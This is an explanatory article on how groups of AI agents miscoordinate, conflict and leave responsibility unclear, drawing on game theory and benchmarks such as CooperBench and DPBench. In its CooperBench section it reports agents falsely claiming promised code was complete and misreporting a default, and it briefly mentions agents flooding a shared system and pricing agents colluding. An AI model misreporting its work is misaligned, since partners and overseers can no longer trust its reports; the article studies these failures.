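# Miscoordination, conflict and unclear responsibility among interacting AI agents

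## Three ways a group of AI agents can fail

An AI agent is an AI model, today usually a large language model, that runs in a loop in which it plans a step, acts through software tools and observes the result. A multi-agent system consists of two or more agents whose actions affect one another, whether or not anyone designed them to work together. Such a group can fail even when every agent follows its instructions. Miscoordination occurs when agents that share a goal get in each other's way. Conflict occurs when agents with different goals work against each other until both sides are worse off. After a failure, it can also be unclear which agent caused it and which person or organisation is responsible.

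### How agents come to share a system

A chatbot produces an answer and waits, while an agent works in a loop in which its own actions supply its next input. For example, an agent that repairs a program edits the code, runs the tests, reads the error messages and tries another edit. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a study that the Gradient Institute prepared for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) count a system as an agent only if it has this loop. An agent's trace is the sequence of messages, tool calls and results from a run, and investigators depend on it to reconstruct what the agent did.

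Each agent acts on behalf of a principal, the person or organisation that authorises it. One principal may have several agents. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) gives some reasons for using several: parts of a job may have to be done separately and at the same time, the whole job may be too complex for one agent, and a group can keep working when one member breaks down. Some groups have a coordinator, a single agent that directs all the others or serves every user. In a peer-to-peer team, the agents can message one another and none is in charge.

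Agents also end up in the same system without any such plan. Reid and colleagues consulted companies in mid-2026 and found that few had deliberately connected their agents to one another, except in programming, where a coding agent may start helper agents for parts of a task. But assistants working for different employees can still interact through the documents, calendars and codebases those employees share. *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases* (2026) examines this situation in programming, where several people working on one codebase each give a task to their own agent, and an agent may not know that the others exist.

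Agents can also draw on the same money or appointments. In an example from Reid and colleagues, a company gives a team of agents one daily allowance of credit for a paid online service. *When AI agents interact* (Solomon, 2026) lists booking appointments among the jobs that Australian organisations now give to agents. Two agents can easily try to book the same appointment.

### One goal, incompatible actions

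Hammond and colleagues sort failures in groups of AI agents by the agents' objectives and by whether cooperation is wanted. Miscoordination is a failure to cooperate despite having the same objective, while conflict is a failure to cooperate because objectives differ. The third category is collusion, where agents cooperate when they should not, for instance when the pricing agents of rival shops keep prices high at customers' expense. Collusion can be set aside here because its causes and remedies differ from those of failed cooperation.

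An invented example shows the difference between miscoordination and conflict. Two coding agents, A and B, maintain a company's website for selling concert tickets. An engineer tells both to fix the site's bugs. Two bugs are open, one on the login page and one on the payment page. If the agents take different bugs, they fix both. If they take the same one, each writes its own repair into the same file, the later save overwrites the earlier one, and the other bug stays open.

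Game theorists write this kind of situation as a payoff table. The rows are A's choices and the columns are B's. Each cell lists A's payoff, then B's. Here the payoff is the number of bugs the pair fixes, so the two numbers in each cell are equal.

| | B takes the login bug | B takes the payment bug |
|---|---|---|
| **A takes the login bug** | 1, 1 | 2, 2 |
| **A takes the payment bug** | 2, 2 | 1, 1 |

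An equilibrium is a set of choices from which no agent gains by changing its own choice alone. Suppose A takes the login bug and B the payment bug. If A alone switched, both agents would be working on the payment bug and the total fixed would drop from 2 to 1. The same would happen if B alone switched, so this pair of choices is an equilibrium. The reverse, with A on payment and B on login, is also an equilibrium. Nothing in the table favours either arrangement, so an agent that cannot see what the other is doing has to guess. The agents will choose the same bug half the time if each tosses a coin, fixing 1.5 bugs on average, and every time if both follow the same sensible rule, such as "start with the most obvious bug".

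Something close to this happened at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. Its researcher Nicholas Carlini had a group of Claude agents write a C compiler, a program that translates C code into instructions a processor can execute. According to InfoQ (2026), Carlini used no coordinator, and each agent mostly picked the "next most obvious" problem. This worked well while hundreds of separate tests were failing, because each agent could take a different one. But compiling the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, was one giant task. Anthropic describes how every agent hit the same bug, fixed it, and overwrote the others' changes. The agents had one principal and one goal, so competing interests can't explain the clash. Carlini kept the goal the same but had each agent compile part of the kernel with GCC, an established compiler, which spread the agents over different bugs.

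Hammond and colleagues count agents as sharing a goal only if they rank all outcomes identically. Instructions with the same wording are not enough. If A and B are both told to "get your own change into Friday's release" and the release has room for one change, they are rivals. The strict definition is useful in practice because it provides a best result to measure against. The agents miscoordinate to the extent that they fall short of that result, and a collision on Monday leaves them exactly one bug short.

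### Different goals and a loss for both

On Tuesday the head of sales tells A to keep the pages fast, and the head of finance tells B to cut the hosting bill. Both jobs depend on the same setting, the number of servers that run the site. Ten servers would be best for A's instruction and two for B's, while six would give decent speed at a tolerable price. Each agent can accept six, or it can reset the number to its own ideal whenever it finds a different one. If both keep resetting it, the number swings between two and ten all day and customers lose their bookings at every change.

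The payoffs now run from 0 to 4 and express how well an outcome serves that agent's principal.

| | B accepts six | B resets to two |
|---|---|---|
| **A accepts six** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A resets to ten** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B accepts six, A gets 4 by resetting and 3 by accepting. If B resets, A gets 1 by resetting and 0 by accepting. Resetting is better for A either way, and the same arithmetic applies to B. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which the only equilibrium is for both to reset and get 1 each, although both would get 3 if they accepted six.

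Hammond and colleagues define conflict through the Pareto frontier, the set of outcomes in which no agent can do better without another doing worse. When agents' interests partly overlap, any outcome off the frontier counts as conflict. They acknowledge that this definition is broad, since it covers an overfished lake as well as wars and lawsuits. In the server table, only the cell where both agents get 1 counts as conflict, because both would do better in the cell where each gets 3. The cell where B gets 4 and A gets 0 is on the frontier, so it isn't conflict under this definition, though it may be unfair and bad for ticket sales.

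The equilibria depend on the payoffs. Suppose the swings crashed the site, so that both agents got −1 when both reset. Then an agent that expects the other to reset does better to give way, since 0 is more than −1. The table now has two equilibria, one in which A gives way and one in which B does, and each agent does better when the other gives way. The term "partly opposed interests" covers both situations and many others.

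A and B each did what their principal asked on Tuesday, so more obedient agents would not have prevented the clash. A central point for Hammond and colleagues is that alignment research, which tries to make an AI system act on its principal's wishes, does not prevent conflict between agents whose principals want different things. In the ticket company, the heads of sales and finance disagree, and they may not know it because neither has seen the other's instruction.

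### An outage that nobody can assign

By Saturday evening B has cut the number of servers to two. A third agent, C, manages the database. Because only two servers are running, C lowers the limit on database connections to save memory. An hour later A raises the number of servers to ten. All the new servers try to connect at once, the database rejects the connections, and the company sells no tickets for three hours.

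The engineers who come in on Sunday face two separate questions. The first is which agent caused the outcome, and at which step (causal attribution). The second is who authorised the agent that acted (principal attribution). Reid and colleagues draw this distinction and describe how each kind of attribution can fail.

Causal attribution can fail because the record has gaps, for instance if nobody logged C's change to the connection limit. Better logging would fill those gaps, but attribution can also fail with a complete record when the step that mattered is hard to find among thousands. Researchers have begun to automate that search. In the hardest case there is no such step, because the harm arose from several actions that were each reasonable. Reid and colleagues call this diffuse causation and hold that the outcome can be attributed only to the participating agents together. The ticket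 outage comes close to this case, since the site would have stayed up if any one of B's cut, C's new limit or A's increase had been undone.

Principal attribution fails for more ordinary reasons. All the company's agents may log in through one shared account, so the entry for the change from two servers to ten includes no agent's or person's name. A may take requests from both sales and engineering without anyone recording who sent which request. Or the company may have given A its own identity but never linked it to a responsible person. According to Reid and colleagues, mature standards already provide the technology to close these gaps, at least where one organisation runs all the agents.

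Answering one of the questions does not answer the other. The engineers might be certain that A's increase set off the outage and still not know whose instructions A was following. A ticket buyer might not know which agent did what, but knows where to complain because all the agents belong to the ticket company. If the agents belonged to different companies, each with logs the others could not read, the buyer would no longer know where to complain. Hammond and colleagues add that even when every agent has a known owner, it can be unclear how to divide responsibility for a harm among them.

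### Telling the failures apart

Someone who looks only at the history of changes would find it hard to tell Monday from Tuesday, because on both days A wrote something, B replaced it, and neither agent reported an error. *When Sub-Agents Work in Parallel* (2026) describes a case in which two helper agents each deleted and recreated the same temporary directory. They were working on the same task, and each was setting up files for its own tests, but a list of their file operations alone would look like a fight. It is just as easy to mistake a real conflict for poor coordination, since programmers who share a codebase can give their agents contradictory requirements without noticing. Experimenters have also created such conflicts deliberately, by giving agents incompatible orders for migrating the same software.

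One way to tell the cases apart is to ask what would change if each agent knew the other's plan. In the bug table, if A learns that B has taken the login bug, A will take the payment bug, and both gain. A single announcement is enough because neither agent has a reason to lie in it or depart from it afterwards, as Hammond and colleagues point out for agents with the same preferences. In the server table, the same knowledge changes nothing, because resetting is better for A whatever B plans. A promise from B to accept six gives A little reassurance, since B would gain by breaking it.

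The two failures need different remedies. A list of who is working on what, or a lock that lets only one agent edit a file at a time, would have prevented Monday's problem. On Tuesday, a lock would just give the setting to whichever agent took it first. Someone with authority over both sales and finance needs to choose the number, or there needs to be a rule that penalizes an agent for resetting it. An engineer who mistakes Tuesday's conflict for miscoordination will give the agents a chat channel, and they will keep resetting the number. Treating Monday's miscoordination as a conflict may lead the engineer to remove one agent, which halves the workforce over a problem that one message would have solved.

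Hammond and colleagues think miscoordination will tend to shrink as AI systems get better at communicating and at predicting one another, whereas greater capability may make conflict worse. They offer no measurements for this forecast, but the two tables make it plausible. An agent that predicts its partner well avoids the collision over bugs, while a more capable agent in the server example might reset the number faster.

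To diagnose the problem, the engineers need to see the changes, the instructions each agent received, and the traces that connect the two. If the agents share one account and keep their traces in separate places, the engineers may be unable to tell whether the agents accidentally interfered with each other or two departments gave them incompatible instructions.

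## Why agents with the same goal can still choose incompatible actions

The two agents fixing bugs on the ticket website had two arrangements that worked equally well, and they had no way to know which one to use. Game theorists call this the equilibrium selection problem. Agents can fail to solve it even when they are competent, want the same result and know that the others want it too.

### Meeting without having agreed where

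In the simplest case, the agents have to make the same choice. Suppose two agents must save their halves of a document in the same folder, and k folders would do equally well. If each picks at random, the second agent matches the first with probability 1/k, which is 1/2 for two folders and 1/10 for ten.

People often do better than those odds. The economist Thomas Schelling, in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), asked students when and where they would meet a stranger in New York City if the two could not communicate. The most common answer was noon at the information booth in Grand Central Terminal. The station is no better than any other meeting place, but it is prominent, and each student could expect others to think of it. Schelling called such a solution a focal point. Its prominence comes from names and associations that the payoff table leaves out, so it helps only players who share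 them.

The philosopher David Lewis explained in *Convention* (1969) how a solution to a coordination problem can last. He defined a convention as a regularity in a recurring situation that people follow, expect others to follow, and prefer to follow as long as the others do. A different regularity would have worked about as well, as with driving on the left or the right. A newcomer therefore can't work out the convention from the payoffs and has to observe it or hear about it.

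Language models also have focal points, though not always the same ones as people. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) tested more than 20 models on multiple-choice questions from earlier experiments with people in Amsterdam and Nottingham, in which players succeed if they pick the same answer. It measured how likely two randomly drawn players were to agree, relative to chance. In the main comparison, which used open-weight models, the models agreed more than people did when told simply to pick an answer. When told to coordinate, they remained competitive with the Amsterdam participants but did clearly worse than the Nottingham ones, whose agreement often relied on cultural associations. More reasoning didn't help, and OpenAI's GPT-oss-120B often wrote an elaborate rationale and then chose the first option in the list, which the experimenters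 had shuffled.

### When the agents must not match

The bug table poses the reverse problem, since the agents succeed only if they choose differently. If n agents each pick one of n slots at random, there are n^n possible combinations of picks. In n! of these, every agent has its own slot, so the chance of no collisions is n!/n^n.

| Agents and slots | Chance of no collision |
|---|---|
| 2 | 50% |
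| 3 | 22% |
| 5 | 3.8% |
| 10 | 0.04% |

Spare slots help, but slowly. Ten agents need 69 slots before the chance of no collision passes one half.

Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026) prove in *Theory of Scene* that when all the agents draw independently from the same probabilities, no shared habit can avoid collisions better than choosing uniformly at random. If two agents each take slot i with probability pᵢ, they collide with probability p₁² + p₂² + …. This sum is smallest when all the slots are equally likely, so any shared preference, however sensible, makes a collision more likely.

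Identical, deterministic agents are the extreme case. *Opinion-Guided Layered Strategies for Decentralized Coordination* (2026) gives the example of two identical robots that start midway between two charging bays, each with room for one robot. Whatever deterministic rule they share, both go to the same bay. Trying again doesn't help, because they respond to the collision in the same way.

Something has to make the agents differ, and one option is chance. *Randomness is sometimes necessary for coordination* (2026) describes a scheme in which each agent generates a string of random bits and shares it, and the order of the strings determines who does what. This fails only if two strings are the same. Another option is a convention based on some difference the agents already have. Lewis's example was a telephone call that gets cut off. If both people call back, each finds the line busy, and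 if both wait, nothing happens. In Lewis's home town of Oberlin, Ohio, the custom was that the original caller rang again, so under the same rule one person called and the other waited.

Yuan and colleagues tested whether language models find such a rule for themselves. Two copies of Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, one labeled Leader and the other Follower, had to take eight targets in ten steps, acting at the same time and without messages. In one version, a target counted only if exactly one agent chose it, and in another only if both did. Agents that just reasoned about the scene and acted succeeded in 97% of episodes when they had to meet, but in 41% when they had to split up. The labels alone helped little, since being called "Leader" doesn't determine which targets an agent should take.

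Asking each agent to predict its partner's choice raised the success rate to 73% when the agents had to split up, but lowered it to 87% when they had to meet. An agent that predicts a copy of itself mostly repeats its own reasoning. The agents did best, succeeding at least 99% of the time in both versions of the task, when the prompt told each one to work out what each target required and then use its own label to find its share.

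*Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) found a similar asymmetry across 13 models. Each model played single rounds against a copy of itself and knew it was doing so. Scores were scaled so that 0 is the payoff at the worst symmetric equilibrium, 1 is the best joint result and −1 is the worst joint result. Several open-weight models scored below −0.5 in games that required different actions, but above 0 in games that required matching ones. The two commercial models, Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna, did well in nearly all the two-player games. It isn't clear how they chose differently from their copies, but the experiment queried the copies as Player 1 and Player 2, and a strong model might have used those labels to break the tie. Sinishaw and colleagues left the commercial models out of the team games because of the cost, so the poor scores there, mostly below 0 with three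 actions to choose from, come from smaller models.

### Thirty agents and one branch name

The collision formula assumes that agents spread evenly over the options, but real agents may bunch together even when the options are practically unlimited. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes 30 agents, all running the same model, that started work on a computer game at the same moment. Each could create a branch, a separate line of work within the shared code, and give it any name. Eighteen of them chose "mvp-game-loop". Two agents drawn at random from the 30 would share a name at least 35% of the time, more often than if each agent had picked at random from just three names.

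The same thing happened in tasks with even more freedom. In a writing workshop with no guidance on subject, several agents in several runs called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission". In another group, told to make something impressive, over half the agents built either a ray tracer, which renders images by simulating light, or a compiler that can compile itself. Those agents picked similar projects and ran into similar failures even though they could talk to one another.

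Anthropic attributes this to the similarity between agents. Agents with the same model, surrounding software and context will act in much the same way and make much the same mistakes. A bad decision that one person in 30 might make can become a decision that most of the agents make together.

Anthropic asked agents to manage queues of jobs for a system with limited bandwidth, and gave them no other way to coordinate. The agents soon set up background programs that polled the system 30 times a second. In one run the system received 2.4 million job requests and accepted 117, about one in 20,500. Frequent polling makes sense for a single agent with jobs waiting, but it floods the system when every agent does it. This isn't a pure case of miscoordination, because each agent was trying to get its own jobs through. Anthropic reports no comparison with a more varied group of agents, so it's unclear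 how much of the flood came from the agents' similarity and how much from their incentive to put their own jobs first.

Anthropic expects agents outside the laboratory to vary more, since they will have different histories and won't all be Claude models. It still expects agents facing the same situation to behave more alike than people would.

### Five agents and five forks

When agents each need several shared resources at once, making the same choice can block them all. *DPBench* (Hasan and BusiReddyGari, 2026) measures this with the dining philosophers problem, which goes back to Edsger Dijkstra in 1965. Five agents sit round a table with one fork between each pair of neighbours, and an agent needs both adjacent forks to eat. At each of up to 30 steps, an agent can take the left fork, take the right fork, put down what it holds, or wait. If all five take the left fork on the first step,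 no forks remain and nobody can eat. This is a deadlock, in which every agent holds something that another agent needs.

All five agents in a group ran the same model. They were told to avoid deadlock, maximise the group's meals and share them fairly, so they had a common goal. The experiment counted a deadlock as soon as every fork was taken and no agent had two, even though an agent could still put its fork down. It also counted episodes that ran out of time. The table shows the share of episodes that ended in deadlock when the agents couldn't communicate.

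| Model | All act at once | One acts at a time |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 13% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 25% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 55% | 60% |
| Grok 4.1 | 70% | 25% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 77% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 90% | 0% |

Random choice did best at avoiding deadlock, as one would expect if the trouble comes from agents doing the same thing. But each figure comes from only 20 to 30 episodes, so the gap between GPT-5.2 and random choice could be luck. Random agents also ate less than GPT-5.2, averaging 0.30 meals per step across the table compared with 0.45, though they ate more than Gemini, which averaged 0.15. Taking turns removed the deadlock problem for most models because later agents could see which forks were gone. Claude Opus 4.5 still failed when taking turns because it waited so often that its episodes ran out of time.

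Hasan and BusiReddyGari then kept Gemini 2.5 Flash and changed the conditions. Deadlock was at 87% with one exchange of messages before each action and fell to 0% with three. All five agents announce their plans at once, so they need further rounds to revise plans that clash. A single message would have been enough in the bug example, where one agent announces its choice and the other adapts. Letting the agents remember the last three or five steps made no detectable difference.

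Short additions to the prompt worked as well as negotiation. Deadlock fell to 5% when the prompt told agents to think about what their neighbours would do, and to 0% when it told them to sometimes wait a turn or two instead of always grabbing forks. It also fell to 0% when a fixed rule had even-numbered agents take the right fork first and odd-numbered agents the left. The fixed rule produced 0.73 meals per step and the waiting rule only 0.28, so random delay prevented deadlock but left agents idle.

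A larger table also reduced deadlock. With ten agents, Gemini's deadlock rate fell from 90% to 10%. In the collision formula, extra agents make failure more likely because all of them must take separate slots and a single collision counts as failure. A deadlock at the table requires every agent to be stuck at the same moment, so one agent that gets both forks is enough to prevent it.

Hasan and BusiReddyGari conclude that the rules of interaction, rather than the model's capability, determine the outcome. Their data don't fully support this, because they tested repeated exchanges of messages and the different prompts only on Gemini 2.5 Flash, the model with the most room to improve.

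### Conventions that strangers don't know

An agent can learn conventions by practising with copies of itself. This method, called self-play, has produced superhuman programs for chess and Go. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) illustrates a weakness of self-play in cooperative games with an example in which two strangers each pull one of ten levers. If they pull the same lever, they score 1 point for any of the first nine and 0.9 for the tenth.

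In self-play, an agent and its copy settle on one of the nine better levers, because matching on one of those earns 1 instead of 0.9. Chance during training determines which of the nine they choose. Two agents from separate training runs therefore match with probability 1/9 and earn about 0.11 on average. They would have earned 0.9 by both pulling the worse lever, the only one whose reward differs from all the others.

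Other-Play changes the training objective used in self-play. If J(π₁, π₂) is the average score when one player follows strategy π₁ and the other follows π₂, self-play maximises J(π₁, π₂). Other-Play maximises the average of J(π₁, φ(π₂)), where φ is a random relabelling that leaves the game unchanged, such as swapping the names of the nine equal levers. Under this objective, the strategy "pull lever 3" averages only 0.11, because the relabelled partner is equally likely to pull any of the nine. The 0.9 lever keeps its name under every relabelling, so pulling it still scores 0.9. The agent therefore learns not to rely on arbitrary conventions.

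Hu and colleagues also tried this in Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own and give limited hints. The card colours are interchangeable, and the top score is 25. Ordinary self-play agents averaged 24.0 with their training partners and 2.5 with agents from separate training runs. In one pair, an agent gave a colour hint to mean "discard your first card", and its partner took it to mean "play your second card". Other-Play raised the average with unfamiliar agents to 15.3, or 22.1 when combined with an extra training task. In a small trial, 20 members of a board game club averaged 15.8 with an Other-Play agent and 9.2 with a self-play agent.

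Other-Play requires a designer to list the game's symmetries in advance. It also assumes that the partner's designer uses Other-Play. Even then, two teams might program it differently. In *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026) built 11 versions with different technical settings and tested them in the cooperative game Yokai. Agents scored 4.89 on average with partners from the same version and 4.85 with partners from other versions, so the settings hardly mattered in that game.

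Language models learn conventions from their training text and may not treat them as arbitrary. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) uses a game in which Alice sees a cat or a dog and Bob has to guess which. A correct guess earns the pair 10 points and a wrong one loses 10. Alice can switch on a light without losing points, but she and Bob have never agreed what it means. She can also give up 5 points to remove a wall so that Bob sees the animal, which guarantees a total of 5. If Bob is equally likely to read the light correctly or wrongly, signalling earns 0 on average, so removing the wall is the best choice with a stranger.

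Gemini 3 Pro, playing Alice, noted that neither meaning was inherently better and then used the light to mean "cat". GPT-5.2, playing Bob, called "dog" the natural reading. Coordination got worse when a model was told that its partner was an identical copy. GPT-5.2 went from removing the wall in about 75% of cases to about 5%. It then switched the light on for both animals, so the signal carried no information.

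Hayler and colleagues got the agents to remove the wall consistently by adding a short text that told them to avoid arbitrary conventions, which is roughly Other-Play expressed in words. But the text can make agents too cautious. In games that gave them time to build a convention together, they kept taking the safe option. When Yuan and colleagues tried the same idea in their target task, agents succeeded in meeting 67% of the time, compared with 97% without it.

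Some newer models can write programs that coordinate well with unfamiliar partners. In *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*, Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents two hours to write a program that would play well with independently written partners, but let them test it only in self-play. On six layouts of Overcooked V2, a cooking game, paired programs from separate runs of GPT-6 Astra averaged between 137 and 211 points, while Other-Play agents had averaged between −11 and 62. Programs by different models also worked together, and the best pairing was GPT-6 Astra with Claude Fable 5.1. Weaker models did worse.

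The results depended on the instruction as much as on the model. When Chirra and colleagues asked for the highest score in self-play instead, the more capable models wrote programs that lost more when paired with an unfamiliar partner. Greater capability made the models better at exploiting private conventions as well as avoiding them. These results come from programs that an agent had tested and revised, while Hayler and colleagues' guessing game tested models choosing their moves directly. In that game, GPT-5.6 Sol, a newer model, removed the wall far less often than GPT-5.2.

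If a convention already exists, a written description of it can be enough for an agent to coordinate with partners that follow it. Claude Fable 5.1's Hanabi programs averaged 14.9 points when paired with a bot that follows a set of human conventions. After the agent read a description of those conventions, its programs averaged 20.3, close to the 21.1 that the bot averages with a copy of itself.

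### Whether mixing models helps

Using different models can make agents less likely to collide when they should split up, but also less likely to make the same choice when they should work together. Suppose two agents independently choose between a login bug and a payment bug. If both run a model that picks the login bug with probability 0.9, they split up only 18% of the time. If one instead runs a model that picks the payment bug with probability 0.9, they split up 82% of the time. But if the task changes so that both agents must work on the same bug, the mixed pair succeeds only 18% of the time, while the identical pair succeeds 82% of the time.

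Yuan and colleagues prove a general version of this trade-off. Take the smaller of the two agents' probabilities for each option and add these up to get their overlap, which is 1 if the agents have identical probabilities and 0 if there is no option that both might choose. The chance that the agents choose the same option can't exceed the overlap, and they are certain to choose different options only if the overlap is 0. So no fixed mix of models is best for a job in which agents must divide some tasks and share others.

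Aharon and colleagues found that models from the same family agreed with each other substantially more often than models from different families, which suggests that related models share more conventions. Gemini 3 Pro did well when paired with itself in the cat-and-dog game because it always gave the light the same meaning, but it did badly with other models. The strongest coding agents in Chirra and colleagues' tests were an exception, since their programs stayed compatible even when the agents came from different developers.

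Variety is less certain to help agents avoid collisions. In the El Farol bar problem, people want to go to a bar only if it isn't crowded. According to *Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (2026), simple agents in such models can keep attendance near capacity when their strategies are diverse and uncorrelated. But *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes* (2026) reports that mixing models increased overload when the shared resource was scarce. The agents in that study had to decide whether to request the resource without knowing its capacity or how many other agents there were. One possible reason for the result is that when a resource is very scarce, nearly all agents must make the same choice to hold back if they are to avoid overload. Different models may also provide less variety than expected, since Yuan and colleagues cite several studies in which separate models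 gave strikingly similar answers.

Someone who controls all the agents can avoid the trade-off by keeping the model the same and numbering the agents. Under the even-and-odd rule for the forks, every copy had the same instructions but chose which fork to take first based on its number. Agents from different companies would first have to agree on who assigns the numbers.

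## How joint work breaks down between agents

Numbering the agents can settle who does which part of a job, but the parts still have to fit together. Suppose the ticket company asks agent A to add discount codes to its checkout page and agent B to add group bookings. Each agent edits its own copy of the code. This prevents the overwriting that happened on Monday, but any mismatch between the changes stays hidden until someone combines the two copies.

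### Combining two agents' changes

Programmers usually combine copies with Git, a program that tracks versions of code. Each agent's work becomes a patch, a list of lines to add and remove. When two patches change different parts of a file, Git applies both. When they change the same lines in different ways, Git reports a merge conflict, and someone has to decide what those lines should be.

A merge without conflicts can still produce a broken program. In an example from *Verifying Coordination in Parallel Coding Agents* (2026), one agent renames a field in an interface while another writes code that uses the old name. Git reports no conflict because the edits don't overlap. Each agent's version looks correct when checked alone, so the fault appears only after the merge.

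In *CooperBench*, Khatua, Zhu and colleagues (2026) measured how often pairs of agents get through this step. They wrote 199 small features, averaging 52 changed lines each, for 12 open-source libraries. Each of the 652 tasks combines two features for the same version of a library. For every group of features, the experimenters also wrote a single solution that passes all the tests, which shows that the features are compatible. But in 77% of tasks, the separate reference solutions for the two features conflict, so the agents have a reason to coordinate.

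Each agent sees only the description of its own feature and works in an isolated environment. Either agent can send messages at any time, and the other sees them in its prompt at its next step. The agents are told in the prompt that the two patches will end up in one program and that they should exchange exact line numbers.

When both agents have finished, the evaluation software tries an ordinary Git merge. If that doesn't produce a program that passes the tests, it tries keeping both agents' lines. If that fails too, it uses a small language model trained to resolve trivial conflicts such as formatting differences. The pair succeeds only if the merged program passes the tests for both features.

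### Two agents do worse than one

For comparison, Khatua and colleagues gave both features to a single agent. They put the success rate of pairs running GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 25%, about half that of one agent. The counts in their appendix give slightly higher figures:

| Model | One agent writes both features | Two agents write one each |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 48% | 28% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47% | 26% |
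| MiniMax-M2 | 36% | 14% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 22% | 13% |
| Qwen3-30B | 6% | 5% |

Working in pairs reduced performance most on tasks of medium difficulty. Khatua and colleagues suggest that easy tasks leave agents with spare effort for coordinating. On the hardest tasks, a single agent usually fails too, so working in pairs can't reduce performance much.

Weak programming can't explain the whole gap. In the October 2026 version of their study, Khatua and colleagues looked at pairs of features that the agents could each write alone, and the best models still failed on about half of these pairs. They also cite *The Collaboration Gap* (Davidson, Fourney and colleagues, 2025), which found that models that could do a task alone got worse when they had to collaborate.

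Adding more agents lowered success further. On 46 tasks, it fell from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four. Part of this drop may simply reflect the larger number of features that had to pass. If each agent brings its own feature and all must pass, a 68.6% success rate for two agents implies about 83% per feature. At that rate, three agents would succeed 57% of the time and four 47%. The measured rates are well below these, which suggests that coordination also got harder. But the 46 tasks came from only three groups of features, and pairs did far better on them than on the benchmark as a whole.

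### Agreeing where to edit but not what to build

Agents spent up to a fifth of their steps on messages, but the messages didn't raise their success rate. GPT-5 pairs succeeded 27.9% of the time with or without them.

The messages prevented merge conflicts. When the evaluation used only an ordinary Git merge, GPT-5 pairs succeeded 20.4% of the time with messages and 13.9% without. The advantage disappeared when the evaluation also used its two other merge methods. So the agents had mostly avoided conflicts that software could resolve anyway, and the harder disagreements remained.

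In one of the failures, two agents had to extend a function in Jinja, a Python library that fills in text templates. The function sorts items into groups, such as users by state. Agent 1 had to add an option that controls whether "CA" and "ca" count as different values, and agent 2 had to add one that reverses the order of the groups. Both options belong in the same few lines at the top of the function.

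The agents exchanged ten messages totalling over 3,000 words and agreed on which lines to edit and in what order. To avoid a merge conflict, agent 2 put both options into its patch. It then reported that agent 1's option was on by default, when it should have been off. Agent 1 had mentioned the right default earlier, but agent 2 never confirmed it and neither agent noticed the discrepancy. Khatua and colleagues argue that a single message stating the default would have prevented the failure.

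When an agent sent a plan in its first turn, 29% of runs had a conflict, compared with 52% otherwise. This correlation doesn't establish that early planning prevented conflicts, since agents may find it easier to plan when a task has an obvious division.

A later experiment supports the distinction between where and what. *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases* tested pairs of Claude Opus 4.8 agents, each with a request from a different programmer. In some tasks, the two requests required incompatible edits to the same code, but a carefully designed program could satisfy both. In others, the agents wrote separate pieces of code that had to work together.

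| What the agents had | Requests collide in the same code | Separate pieces must connect |
|---|---|---|
| One agent with both requests | 62% | 86% |
| Two agents, unaware of each other | 16% | 57% |
| Two agents that can send messages | 20–32% | 63–77% |
| The same, with each also given the other's request | 56% | 83% |

When requests collided, exchanging messages alone recovered a small part of the loss, while knowing the other agent's request recovered most of it. The larger recovery may not be due to that knowledge alone, because the experimenters also told those agents to solve both problems together, and some may have written the whole solution themselves.

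In tasks where the requests collided, 58% of the failures by parallel agents involved two patches that each passed their own tests but wouldn't work in any combination. In tasks where the pieces had to connect, 53% of the failures involved patches that merged without conflict but had mismatched names, function inputs or data formats. In some runs, the agents agreed on a correct design and then each left the merging to the other.

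The experimenters kept a colliding pair of requests only if simply merging the two reference solutions failed. That makes the tasks good for studying coordination, but it also means a company can't use the drop from 62% to 16% to estimate how often its own agents will clash.

### Plans, promises and questions

To find out why messages failed, Khatua and colleagues read 50 unsuccessful runs and assigned each a main cause.

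In 42% of these cases, an agent had explained what it was doing and its partner acted as if that work didn't exist. In one run, agent A announced that it would edit a file and call a function that agent B was writing. B explained exactly where it would insert the list of text filters that the function would use. Although both agents had shared the necessary information, A wrote its patch as though B's code would be absent, and the merge failed.

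In 32% of the runs, an agent broke a promise. One agent promised to add a check at lines 100 to 104 that would run before anything else in a function, and later reported it as complete. The merged program did not contain the check, but the other agent had already done work that assumed it would be there.

The remaining 26% were failures to exchange information at all. In one run, agent A asked agent B which approach it preferred for resolving a conflict without losing any functionality. B never answered, and both continued with assumptions that might not match.

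The broken promise was hard to detect because the partner couldn't see the other agent's copy of the code. Pasting the new lines into a message would have given the partner something to check. Khatua and colleagues speculate, but didn't test, that training makes this problem worse because it teaches models to doubt claims they can't verify, while a partner in a separate workspace often has to accept them.

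The percentages are rough because they come from only 50 runs. The categories also depend on how the reader divides the problems. The version published in October combines broken promises and wrong expectations into one category, and adds another for trouble with version control tools such as Git.

### Newer models on the same tasks

GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both date from 2025, and later models have narrowed the gap. In May 2026 the benchmark's team, publishing as CooperBench (2026), reported that a single GPT-5.5 agent succeeded on 56% of tasks and two equal partners on 51%. A two-agent team with a leader, a shared task list and a shared notepad succeeded on 61%, or 62% without one of its coordination rules.

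The loss from splitting the work between equal partners therefore fell from about 20 percentage points to five. It isn't clear how much of the improvement came from the model, because the partners could now also exchange code through Git and ran in different software. Sharing code also led to a new kind of failure, in which some agents copied each other's changes until both had the same patch, with only one of the two features.

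Most failures still occurred when the two features were combined. In 72% of the failures by equal partners, no tests ran, usually because the submitted patch didn't apply or stopped the program from loading. The team leaders avoided many such failures by combining the features themselves, but this took them about two minutes per task after the other agent had finished.

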